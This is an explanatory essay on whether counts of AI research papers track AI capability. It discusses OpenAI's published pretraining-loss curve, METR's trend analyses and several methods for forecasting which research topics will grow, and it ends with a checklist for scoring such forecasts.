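Movva and colleagues found that applications were the fastest-growing topic among language-model papers in 2023. Benchmark papers, another large group, measure capability and may help raise it by giving developers a target, but they rarely raise it directly. A test of whether paper counts follow capability should therefore count papers on new methods separately, using a language model to label the abstracts and a hand-checked sample to estimate the model's errors.

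### What laboratories do not publish

Even a perfect count of method papers would omit the methods that companies keep secret. In March 2023 OpenAI posted a technical report on GPT-4 that included many test scores. Citing competition and safety, the company withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. A count of arXiv papers would still include the report as one paper in cs.CL, the same as any other.

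In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publication. Current and former staff said that generative AI papers the company considered strategic had to wait six months before publication. Preprints tend to appear about half a year before the conference version, so a delay of that length would cancel their usual lead.

Withholding papers can make the published evidence much less informative while barely changing the total count. A lab that would otherwise post 210 papers a year could hold back its ten most valuable and still post 200, a drop of less than 5 percent. Papers from a few additional interns could more than make up the difference.

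### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, showing progress that the company had not previously reported. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text that was not in its training data, in this case code from OpenAI's codebase.

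Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss. The loss is the average, across tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50, 40 and 25 percent, its loss is (0.69 + 0.92 + 1.39)/3, or 1.0.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for loss, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

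In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 models. All three work at METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems. They found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier pace and less than one year at the later pace.

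The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the test text is a small sample and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. It also raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens. The change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026. But if the newer tokens are longer and harder to predict, the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the break look sharper.

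It seems very unlikely that a count of public papers could have shown the acceleration. In the categories that Kostikova and colleagues studied, papers with a language-model keyword grew 4.8-fold between 2022 and 2024, while OpenAI's loss was falling slowly. In 2025 the topic counts shifted away from pretraining, and reinforcement learning had risen to the top of the Hugging Face list by the middle of the year. Raschka also recalls that reinforcement learning got most of the attention, while pretraining kept improving but was "boring". The steep part of the loss curve began a few months later.

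News about OpenAI might have been a better signal of the break than paper counts were. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break fits what people already knew. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, and in about March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used computing power it already had. gw offers this only as the default explanation, which any alternative should have to beat. It is plausible, and would mean that the research behind the jump had been going on since about 2024, when the loss curve was nearly flat.

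Anthropic's data give some support to the idea that part of the break is particular to OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this curve also steepened in 2026, but less clearly, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test texts, so their loss levels are not comparable.

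Pachocki acknowledges that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, and Kaplan says labs rarely share such data. Both comments help explain why the public didn't see a change that began in February until November.

A sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that capability rose seven times as fast. Techkoll reports that two broad indexes, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break when the loss trend does. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output, for instance when they reason at length before answering. Improvement in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes, as happened between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years in which its products improved greatly. Comparing paper counts with loss alone would have suggested that a large volume of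 research was achieving almost nothing.

### When better AI produces more papers

Since about 2024, AI capability has increasingly influenced the number of papers, because better AI helps people write papers and gives them more to write about. Paper volume and capability would therefore be correlated even if no paper ever improved a system.

In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) looked for signs in arXiv papers that science was accelerating. The number of papers grew fastest in cs.AI, where mentions of language models increased sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and titles and abstracts became more alike. Brand concludes that the biggest effect of language models on open academic science so far may be more research about language models. Papers did not seem to contain more results, as measured by their figures, tables and theorems, and mathematical papers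 did not have fewer errors in their theorems.

Brand also found that output per author had increased, but mostly because papers had more authors. Suppose 100 researchers write 50 papers a year with two authors each, so that each person's name is on one paper. If they switch to four authors per paper and still write 50 papers, each name is on two, so output per author doubles while the total stays the same. Such an increase can't explain a rise in the total, so it is weaker evidence for the effect of AI tools than it appears. However, Brand's data end before the record months of autumn 2026, and newer tools may have changed this pattern.

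Counting discoveries instead of papers avoids the problem that some papers contain little. METR (2026) collected public records of discoveries in several areas and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. It defined a discovery as any advance in public knowledge, including new inventions and more efficient versions of an algorithm. Human Progress quotes METR's findings that discoveries of software security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, while optimizations had not accelerated dramatically. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

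These results suggest that AI's effect on research output varies widely by subject. A rise in papers on software security may reflect many real findings by AI systems, while a similar rise in papers on efficient algorithms would need another explanation. METR adds that labs may well be making discoveries they don't disclose, so the public records may understate the change.

Output has grown even more inside the labs than on arXiv. A July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* discusses Anthropic's report that its contributors add eight times as much code a day as they did before they had AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents make an individual researcher there more than twice as productive. Twofold is a lower bound on the productivity gain, but the gap between it and the eightfold increase in code is a good reason not to treat output as a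 measure of useful work. The same caution applies to paper counts, because a researcher who posts eight papers instead of one has not necessarily done eight times as much useful work.

If AI raises both the volume and the quality of research, papers and capability could drive each other. AI's effect on papers is easier to see, because a chatbot can help thousands of authors within weeks of its release. A paper can affect capability only after a leading lab notices a good idea in it, tests the idea and trains a model with it.

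### Volume and capability since 2024

The period since 2024 is the most interesting for a direct comparison because the pace of both publication and capability improvement changed. The table shows these changes side by side, with OpenAI's loss for reference.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | When it changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submissions, all of arXiv | 10% a year from 2016 | 40% a year to September 2026 | Some time after September 2024 |
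| Epoch Capabilities Index, best models | | About twice the earlier pace | Mid to late 2024 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fell 0.022 a year | Fell 0.156 a year | February 2026 |

The index combines many benchmarks into one score, which is about 130 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and about 150 for GPT-5. The date of its break comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024. Epoch AI's own analysis similarly found that reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

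AI capability seems to have begun improving faster around the time the first reasoning models came out, and submissions seem to have begun growing faster some time later. We would expect this order if capability gains led to more papers, rather than the reverse. If papers had driven the faster improvement, their growth should have picked up before 2024, but submissions to arXiv as a whole had grown at a modest average rate for eight years.

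The evidence is thin, though, because the September 2024 total is the last figure before the surge and doesn't show when the surge began. Computer science has more data points. The number of articles in the field grew by 22 percent a year from January 2022 to January 2025. From then to October 2025 it grew by about 30 percent a year, adjusted for the time of year, but a 5 percent error in that adjustment could put the rate anywhere from 22 to 38 percent. Comparing each month in the full series with the same month a year earlier would be a much better way to find the turning point.

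As nostalgebraist points out, the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models had a similar one only in late 2025. Researchers at both companies could read the same papers on the same day, so published research doesn't easily explain the gap. This suggests that work inside each company mattered more. The evidence is not conclusive, because the R1 paper came out between the two dates and could have helped the companies that were behind.

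The result also depends on the capability measure. Three of Epoch AI's four measures accelerated, and all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth showed no acceleration. It uses a test of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. A count of all language research papers may be a poor match for an index made up largely of code and mathematics.

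METR's time horizon, a popular alternative measure of capability, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the number of papers doubled during each of those steps, it would be wrong to conclude that research had been equally productive in both.

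Growth rates on this measure are at least more reliable than levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The horizon's doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The measurement may also be getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) indicate in the title of METR's November update on AI abilities relevant to AI research.

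A stronger test would compare several topics that each have a count of method papers and their own capability measure, such as mathematics, programming, robotics and image generation. For each topic, the analyst would fix a lag of perhaps one year and check whether growth in papers improves a forecast based on capability alone. Most of the data would have to come from before 2024, because later paper counts partly reflect how much AI tools help authors. Few capability measures go back far enough. Epoch AI's index, for example, starts with a single result from March 2022, which leaves less than two years of early data.

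## Forecasting research directions from topic trends

A forecast of research directions predicts which topics researchers will write about in the next few years. It is easier to check than a capability forecast because readers can compare it with later paper counts. Forecasters mainly extend a topic's past growth, flag topics that pass set thresholds, predict which concepts authors will combine, or look at the role a topic plays in abstracts.

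### Extending a curve

The simplest method assumes that a topic keeps growing at the same rate g each year:

N(t + h) = N(t) × (1 + g)^h

The simplest forecast assumes that the annual number of papers on a topic will keep growing at its current rate. A topic with 100 papers this year will have 338 in the third year from now if it keeps growing by 50 percent a year, but only 173 if growth immediately slows to 20 percent. The method works when growth is steady, but forecasters are usually most interested in topics whose growth is about to change.

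Abolfadl and colleagues automated this approach. For each topic in their 50,000 computer-science papers, the system can fit four kinds of time-series model to the first 80 percent of the data and test them on the rest. It uses the best one to forecast how many papers will appear in the next week, month or year. Topics with a forecast above the median are "strong signals", smaller topics that are rising are "weak signals", and all others are "noise".

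These labels mostly reflect a topic's size. By definition, half of the 24 topics are labeled strong, whether or not they are growing. Anomaly detection was labeled strong in the weekly forecast but noise in the monthly and yearly ones. The typical error in the yearly forecasts was 122 papers, as large as the forecast for anomaly detection itself. Abolfadl and colleagues measured these errors but did not test whether the strong topics later surged.

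### Crowd forecasts of paper counts

People can use information that a fitted curve lacks, such as news that a conference is changing its rules. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has hosted several questions about arXiv paper counts. Tamay (2019) asked how many AI papers would appear in 2019, and another question asked what percentage of them would be in cs.CL (Metaculus, 2019). One 2021 question covered language-processing papers over the following year (Metaculus, 2021), and another covered reinforcement learning (Metaculus, 2021). The table also includes a 2020 forecast from another platform, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021).

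| Question | Crowd forecast | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI papers, 2019 | 27,400 | 27,050 | 1% too high |
| Percentage of AI papers in cs.CL, 2019 | 16.0% | 15.2% | 5% too high |
| AI papers, July to September 2020 | 10,793 | 10,808 | 0.1% too low |
| Language papers, January 2021 to January 2022 | 9,585 | 8,070 | 19% too high |
| Reinforcement-learning papers, same period | 4,031 | 3,380 | 19% too high |

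The 2019 questions were fairly easy because they opened in August, when seven months of papers were already on arXiv. The forecasts made in early 2021 for a full year ahead were much worse, and both outcomes fell below the range the crowd considered 50 percent likely.

A later RAND question had an even more surprising outcome. It asked how many AI papers would appear in the second half of 2021, and closed on the first day of that period. The 66 forecasters together put a 63 percent chance on more than 30,000 papers and a 1 percent chance on fewer than 26,000. The actual number was below 26,000. Doubling the count for July to September 2020 gives about 21,600 papers, so 30,000 would have meant growth of roughly 39 percent in a year. (The true figure is somewhat lower, because autumn is a busy time.)

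These misses probably have the same cause. Forecasters expected the rapid growth of earlier years to continue, but arXiv as a whole barely grew in 2021.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a tournament with prize money. Forecasters overestimated the number of papers but underestimated progress on benchmarks. Forecasts were too high on 15 of the 17 questions about paper counts. For vision, language and reinforcement learning, paper-count forecasts were 6 to 13 percent too high over half a year, 14 to 19 percent over one year and 20 to 23 percent over two years.

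The 17 questions covered overlapping periods, so a single slowdown could have made most of the forecasts wrong. Prieto also cautions that six-month counts may depend more on conference schedules than on underlying growth, and that most questions resolved before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Still, the forecasters erred in opposite directions on papers and benchmarks, which is more evidence that the two can change independently.

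Longer-term forecasts may be too low. Metaculus (2021) asked how many language-processing papers would appear from January 2021 to January 2030, and the last estimate, from March 2025, was 110,000. Contaldi counted 2,880 cs.CL papers in September 2026. At that rate, the period from October 2026 to January 2030 alone would add about 114,000 papers. The question may use a different counting rule, but the estimate looks far too low.

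Two other long-range forecasts can be tested within weeks, because their periods end with 2026. Metaculus (2020) forecast more than 20,000 papers on few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples) since the start of 2020. The median forecast for Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* is 6,972 papers from 2021 through 2026.

### The 2019 forecast that deep learning might end

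Hao (2019) used arXiv data for a bolder forecast in the MIT Technology Review article *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, whose subtitle suggested that the era of deep learning might come to an end. Hao's team downloaded every abstract in arXiv's artificial-intelligence section from 1993 to 18 November 2018 and tracked the words in them.

The team found three trends. Machine learning replaced systems built on hand-written rules, so words such as "logic" and "rule" declined while "data" and "network" became more common. Neural networks grew rapidly in popularity in the early 2010s, and reinforcement learning became more common in the last few years of the data. None of these trends pointed to a decline in deep learning.

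The forecast came from a separate historical argument. Hao wrote that a different technique had dominated each decade, including neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos said the 2020s should be no different.

This step failed. The supposed pattern, in which one technique dominated each decade, covered only six decades. The arXiv data began after the first few of them, so the counts could not test most of the pattern. They also did not support it well for the later decades. Hao reports "steady competition" between methods through the 1990s and 2000s, which is hard to reconcile with the pattern.

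Rule-based systems had declined because they needed so many rules that they were expensive and slow to build. Hao described no similar obstacle that would make researchers abandon deep learning.

Transformers, diffusion models and reasoning models are all forms of deep learning, and they have made it more dominant than it was in 2019. Hao's forecast is hard to score strictly because it said "may" and gave no firm date, but extending the curve for neural networks would have given a better answer.

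### Predicting which concepts authors will combine

A new research direction often starts when somebody combines two existing ideas. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022), Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues tried to predict such combinations. They extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 papers from 1992 to 2020 in cs.AI, cs.LG, cs.NE and stat.ML. They linked two concepts if both appeared in the title or abstract of the same paper, which gave about 17.9 million links.

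The task was to take 10 million pairs of concepts with no link and rank them by how likely they were to be linked one, three or five years later. Krenn and colleagues compared ten methods, several of them from a 2021 competition. Two of the methods use only simple formulas:

popularity score = kᵢ + kⱼ

shared-neighbour score = number of concepts linked to both i and j

Here kᵢ is the number of links that concept i already has. If one concept has 900 links, another has 100, and 60 concepts are linked to both, the pair's scores are 1,000 and 60.

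The best methods fed many such features into machine-learning models. Methods that had to learn their own features did worse. The simple formulas came close to the best methods, which suggests that much of what can be predicted is just that popular concepts keep forming new links with other concepts.

Krenn and colleagues measured success with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of concepts that became linked ranks above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best methods reached 0.93 for pairs that appeared together in at least one later paper, and over 0.995 for pairs that did so in at least three.

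Even with these high scores, most of the flagged pairs could be wrong, because only 1 to 3 percent of the unlinked pairs became linked. The table shows estimated results for 10 million pairs, with a cut-off that catches 80 percent of the true links. The estimates assume that the scores of linked and unlinked pairs follow bell curves of equal width. The 0.1 percent in the second row is an invented figure for the rarer links.

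| AUC | Pairs that become linked | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.93 | 200,000 (2%) | 160,000 | 1,043,000 | 13% |
| 0.995 | 10,000 (0.1%) | 8,000 | 25,000 | 24% |

A precision of 13 percent is more than six times the base rate of 2 percent, so the ranking is useful for narrowing a search. But a researcher who wanted ten real new combinations would have to read about 75 suggestions.

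Many correct predictions would also be uninteresting. The ten most connected concepts include the stock phrases "real world", "experimental result" and "large scale". Predicting that a new technique will soon appear in an abstract alongside "real world" is safe, but it doesn't help researchers choose a project.

The test also gave the methods a small advantage that a real forecaster would not have. The concept list came from papers up to 2020, so a forecast starting from 2016 could include terms that nobody had used yet, which were listed only because later papers used them. One team gave these unseen concepts the features of recently introduced ones, assuming they were about to appear, and this raised its AUC by about 0.02. Krenn and colleagues say they ran many checks for leaked data, but those checks can't remove this advantage because it comes from the list itself.

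Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a link does not show whether it will matter. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) therefore predicts which pairs will attract many citations. Its neural network uses 141 features and, after training on data from 2016, reached an AUC of 0.948 on data from 2019. Highly cited pairs are rare, so this score is also a poor indicator of precision.

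### How authors frame a topic

A topic can play different roles in different papers. For example, diffusion models are the objective in an abstract that reads "we study how diffusion models memorize images", but the method in one that reads "we use a diffusion model to design proteins". *Predicting the Rise and Fall of Scientific Topics* (Prabhakaran, Hamilton and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the roles a topic plays predict whether it will grow.

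They used 2.4 million abstracts from 1991 to 2010 in biochemistry, applied physics, physical chemistry and neuroscience. The procedure had four steps:

1. A topic model found 500 topics in each field.
2. A program labelled each sentence as background, objective, data, design, method, result or conclusion. It had learned to do this from abstracts in which authors had marked the parts themselves, and it was right for 87 percent of sentences.
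3. The team combined the two to find how often each topic appeared in each role.
4. A statistical model used the roles from the first five years to predict whether the topic would grow or decline.

The predictions were right 72.1 percent of the time, compared with 56.1 percent for always predicting the more common outcome. Topics that appeared often as data or methods tended to grow, while those that appeared often as results tended to decline. Stem-cell research, for example, grew over the period and became common in results and background only towards the end. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that a topic with many results is near its peak, whereas researchers are still finding uses for a new method.

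This test was easier than a real forecast because it excluded topics that stayed about the same. In physical chemistry, 44 topics grew, 127 declined and 329 stayed flat. A forecaster does not know in advance which topics will stay flat, and many flat topics would produce false alarms.

The study also compared its predictions only with guesses that ignored a topic's history. Extrapolating each topic's popularity from the first five years would have been a tougher comparison, and might have been as accurate as the study's method. This approach may work less well for AI, because so many AI papers present a method that the role would distinguish topics less well.

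### An early-warning rule for surges

Khanbayov and Kurban tested a threshold rule on AI itself, using their counts of papers at five conferences. The rule flags a topic if it meets four criteria:

- **Recent:** it first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- **Accelerating:** its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- **Widespread:** it appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
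- **Still small:** it had between 5 and 300 papers in the year.

Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021, then applied the rule to the 223 topics with at least 10 papers in 2022. They counted a topic as surging if it had at least three times as many papers in any year from 2023 to 2025 as it had in 2022.

| | Surged | Did not surge | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
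| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Precision is 19/71, or 27 percent, and recall is 19/30, or 63 percent. The base rate is 30/223, or 13.5 percent, so a flagged topic was about twice as likely to surge as a topic picked at random. Allowing for chance, the true precision could be from about 17 to 38 percent. That range is calculated as if the topics were independent, although some labels overlap.

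The false alarms included federated learning (training one model on data that stays on many devices), which grew 2.5-fold, and contrastive learning, which grew 2.1-fold. The missed surges included interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold, and generative models, which grew 4.8-fold. Both were too old to meet the first criterion.

This rule looks worse than never flagging any topic when judged by accuracy, the fraction of all topics classified correctly. It was right about 19 + 141 = 160 topics, or 71.7 percent. Never flagging any would have been right about the 193 topics that did not surge, or 86.5 percent.

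But a method that never flags anything finds no surges. Accuracy obscures this failure because it gives false alarms and missed surges equal weight. For a foundation looking for new subjects to fund, a false alarm might waste a day of reading, while a missed surge could mean funding a subject two years late.

Suppose the foundation spends one day on each topic it examines. It would find 30 surges by reading about all 223 topics, at 7.4 days per surge, or 19 by reading about only the flagged topics, at 3.7 days per surge. The rule is worth using if finding a surge is worth more than 3.7 days of work. The other 152 topics contain 11 more surges, so reading about them is also worthwhile if finding a surge is worth more than about 14 days.

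### Weaknesses in the test

The definition of a surge uses raw counts, which depend on how fast the conferences grow. Comparing each topic with its own earlier count does not remove this dependence, although Khanbayov and Kurban say it does. Their total number of papers grew 2.27-fold from 2022 to 2025, so a topic could triple its count by 2025 even if its share of papers rose only 1.32-fold (3/2.27). The rise in share needed to triple a count also differs widely between conferences.

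| Conference | Growth in papers, 2022 to 2025 | Rise in share needed to triple a topic's count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVPR | 1.38-fold | 2.17-fold |
| NeurIPS | 1.97-fold | 1.52-fold |
| ACL | 2.75-fold | 1.09-fold |
| ICML | 2.76-fold | 1.09-fold |
| ICLR | 3.38-fold | 0.89-fold |

A topic that appeared only at ICLR could lose a tenth of its share there and still count as surging, while one that appeared only at the computer-vision conference CVPR would need to more than double its share.

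Small topics can also surge by luck. A topic that had 10 papers in 2022 and kept the same share of papers would be expected to have about 23 in 2025, but random variation would take it to 30 or more about 8 percent of the time. This is a minor problem for topics with 50 papers, but the study does not report how many of its 223 topics were close to the minimum of 10.

A more serious objection is that the test period influenced the choice of criteria. Khanbayov and Kurban chose the four criteria after examining five past cases: transformers, diffusion models, large language models, and two methods for building 3D scenes (neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting). Large language models surged from 2023, and Gaussian splatting first appeared in the data in 2024. The thresholds came from earlier data, but the choice of what to measure drew partly on the outcomes the rule was supposed to predict.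 This probably made the results look better, though nobody can tell by how much.

A cleaner test would be to choose the criteria using surges that ended by, say, 2015, and then apply them to later topics. That would require conference papers from before 2017, when the study's data begin.

The study also needs a comparison with a simpler rule, such as flagging every topic whose count more than doubled in the past year. If that rule did equally well, the other criteria would add nothing. Khanbayov and Kurban have published their topic counts, so the comparison would be quick to run.

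### Topics flagged for 2026 to 2028

The rule flags 126 topics in the 2025 data. Khanbayov and Kurban single out ten of these, mainly for their rapid growth. The last column of the table gives the number of papers each topic would need in its best year from 2026 to 2028 to meet the study's definition of a surge.

| Topic | What it covers | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 | Needed for a surge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
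| Multimodal LLMs | Language models that also handle images or other data | 12 | 67 | 201 |
| Reasoning | Models that work through intermediate steps | 47 | 216 | 648 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Models that look up documents before answering | 22 | 97 | 291 |
| LLM agents | Models that carry out tasks with tools | 12 | 51 | 153 |
| Video generation | Producing video, for example from text | 20 | 84 | 252 |
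| World models | Learned simulations of an environment | 10 | 40 | 120 |
| Flow matching | A way of training image generators, related to diffusion | 30 | 118 | 354 |
| State space models | Alternatives to transformers for long inputs | 11 | 42 | 126 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Working out how a network computes its answers | 27 | 100 | 300 |
| Scaling laws | How performance changes with size and data | 19 | 63 | 189 |

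Some of the study's written projections use a different standard. One is for reasoning to reach perhaps 500 papers a year, a 2.3-fold rise that would not count as a surge. Anyone scoring the forecasts should choose one definition before seeing the results.

The labels also need to be settled. "Agent", "agents", "LLM agents" and "multi-agent system" each passed the rule, so one trend could count as four successes. Merging them into one label and counting each paper once would prevent this.

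If the conferences keep growing as they did from 2022 to 2025, a topic's paper count could again triple with only a 1.32-fold rise in share. Requiring a topic's share to double would be a better test. At the same rate of growth, doubling would take about 4.5 times as many papers by 2028, or roughly 980 for reasoning.

At 27 percent precision, about 34 of the 126 flagged topics would surge. The rule would beat chance only if fewer than 27 percent of all topics surged in the same years.

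Some of these forecasts are also safer than they look. In *The Pulse of AI Research*, papers on agents already made up 7.9 percent of the preprints by March 2026, so a surge in agent papers at the 2026 conferences would surprise few people who follow arXiv. The forecasts for world models and state space models are more informative tests, because each topic had only about 40 papers in 2025.

The rule would have given little advance notice of most of these ten topics, because eight of them had fewer than ten papers in 2023, too few to qualify for a test like the one on the 2022 data. A threshold rule can pick out a topic only after it has started to grow, so it misses topics that authors have barely begun to name.

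### A checklist for published forecasts

1. Look for a number and a date. "Deep learning may soon end" can't be scored, but "at least 648 papers in one year by 2028" can.
2. Check whether the counts support the forecast. In the 2019 article, the counts showed neural networks rising, and the predicted decline came from a separate argument about history.
3. Divide the predicted growth by the expected growth of the whole field. If little is left, the forecast is mostly about the field.
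4. Find out when the forecaster chose the topics, keywords and criteria. Fixing the thresholds early does not help much if the examples behind them come from the test period.
5. Compare the forecast with a simple alternative, such as last year's growth continuing or popular topics staying popular.
6. Ask for precision, recall and the base rate. A high accuracy or AUC can go with a list made up mostly of false alarms.
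7. Check which topics the test left out. Excluding flat topics makes the task easier, and requiring a minimum number of papers excludes the newest ones.
8. Count independent successes. Four labels for one trend, or several questions about the same year, are weaker evidence than they seem.
9. Look for the forecaster's earlier predictions, including the failures. Someone who publishes many forecasts and later mentions only the correct ones will seem skilled even when guessing.
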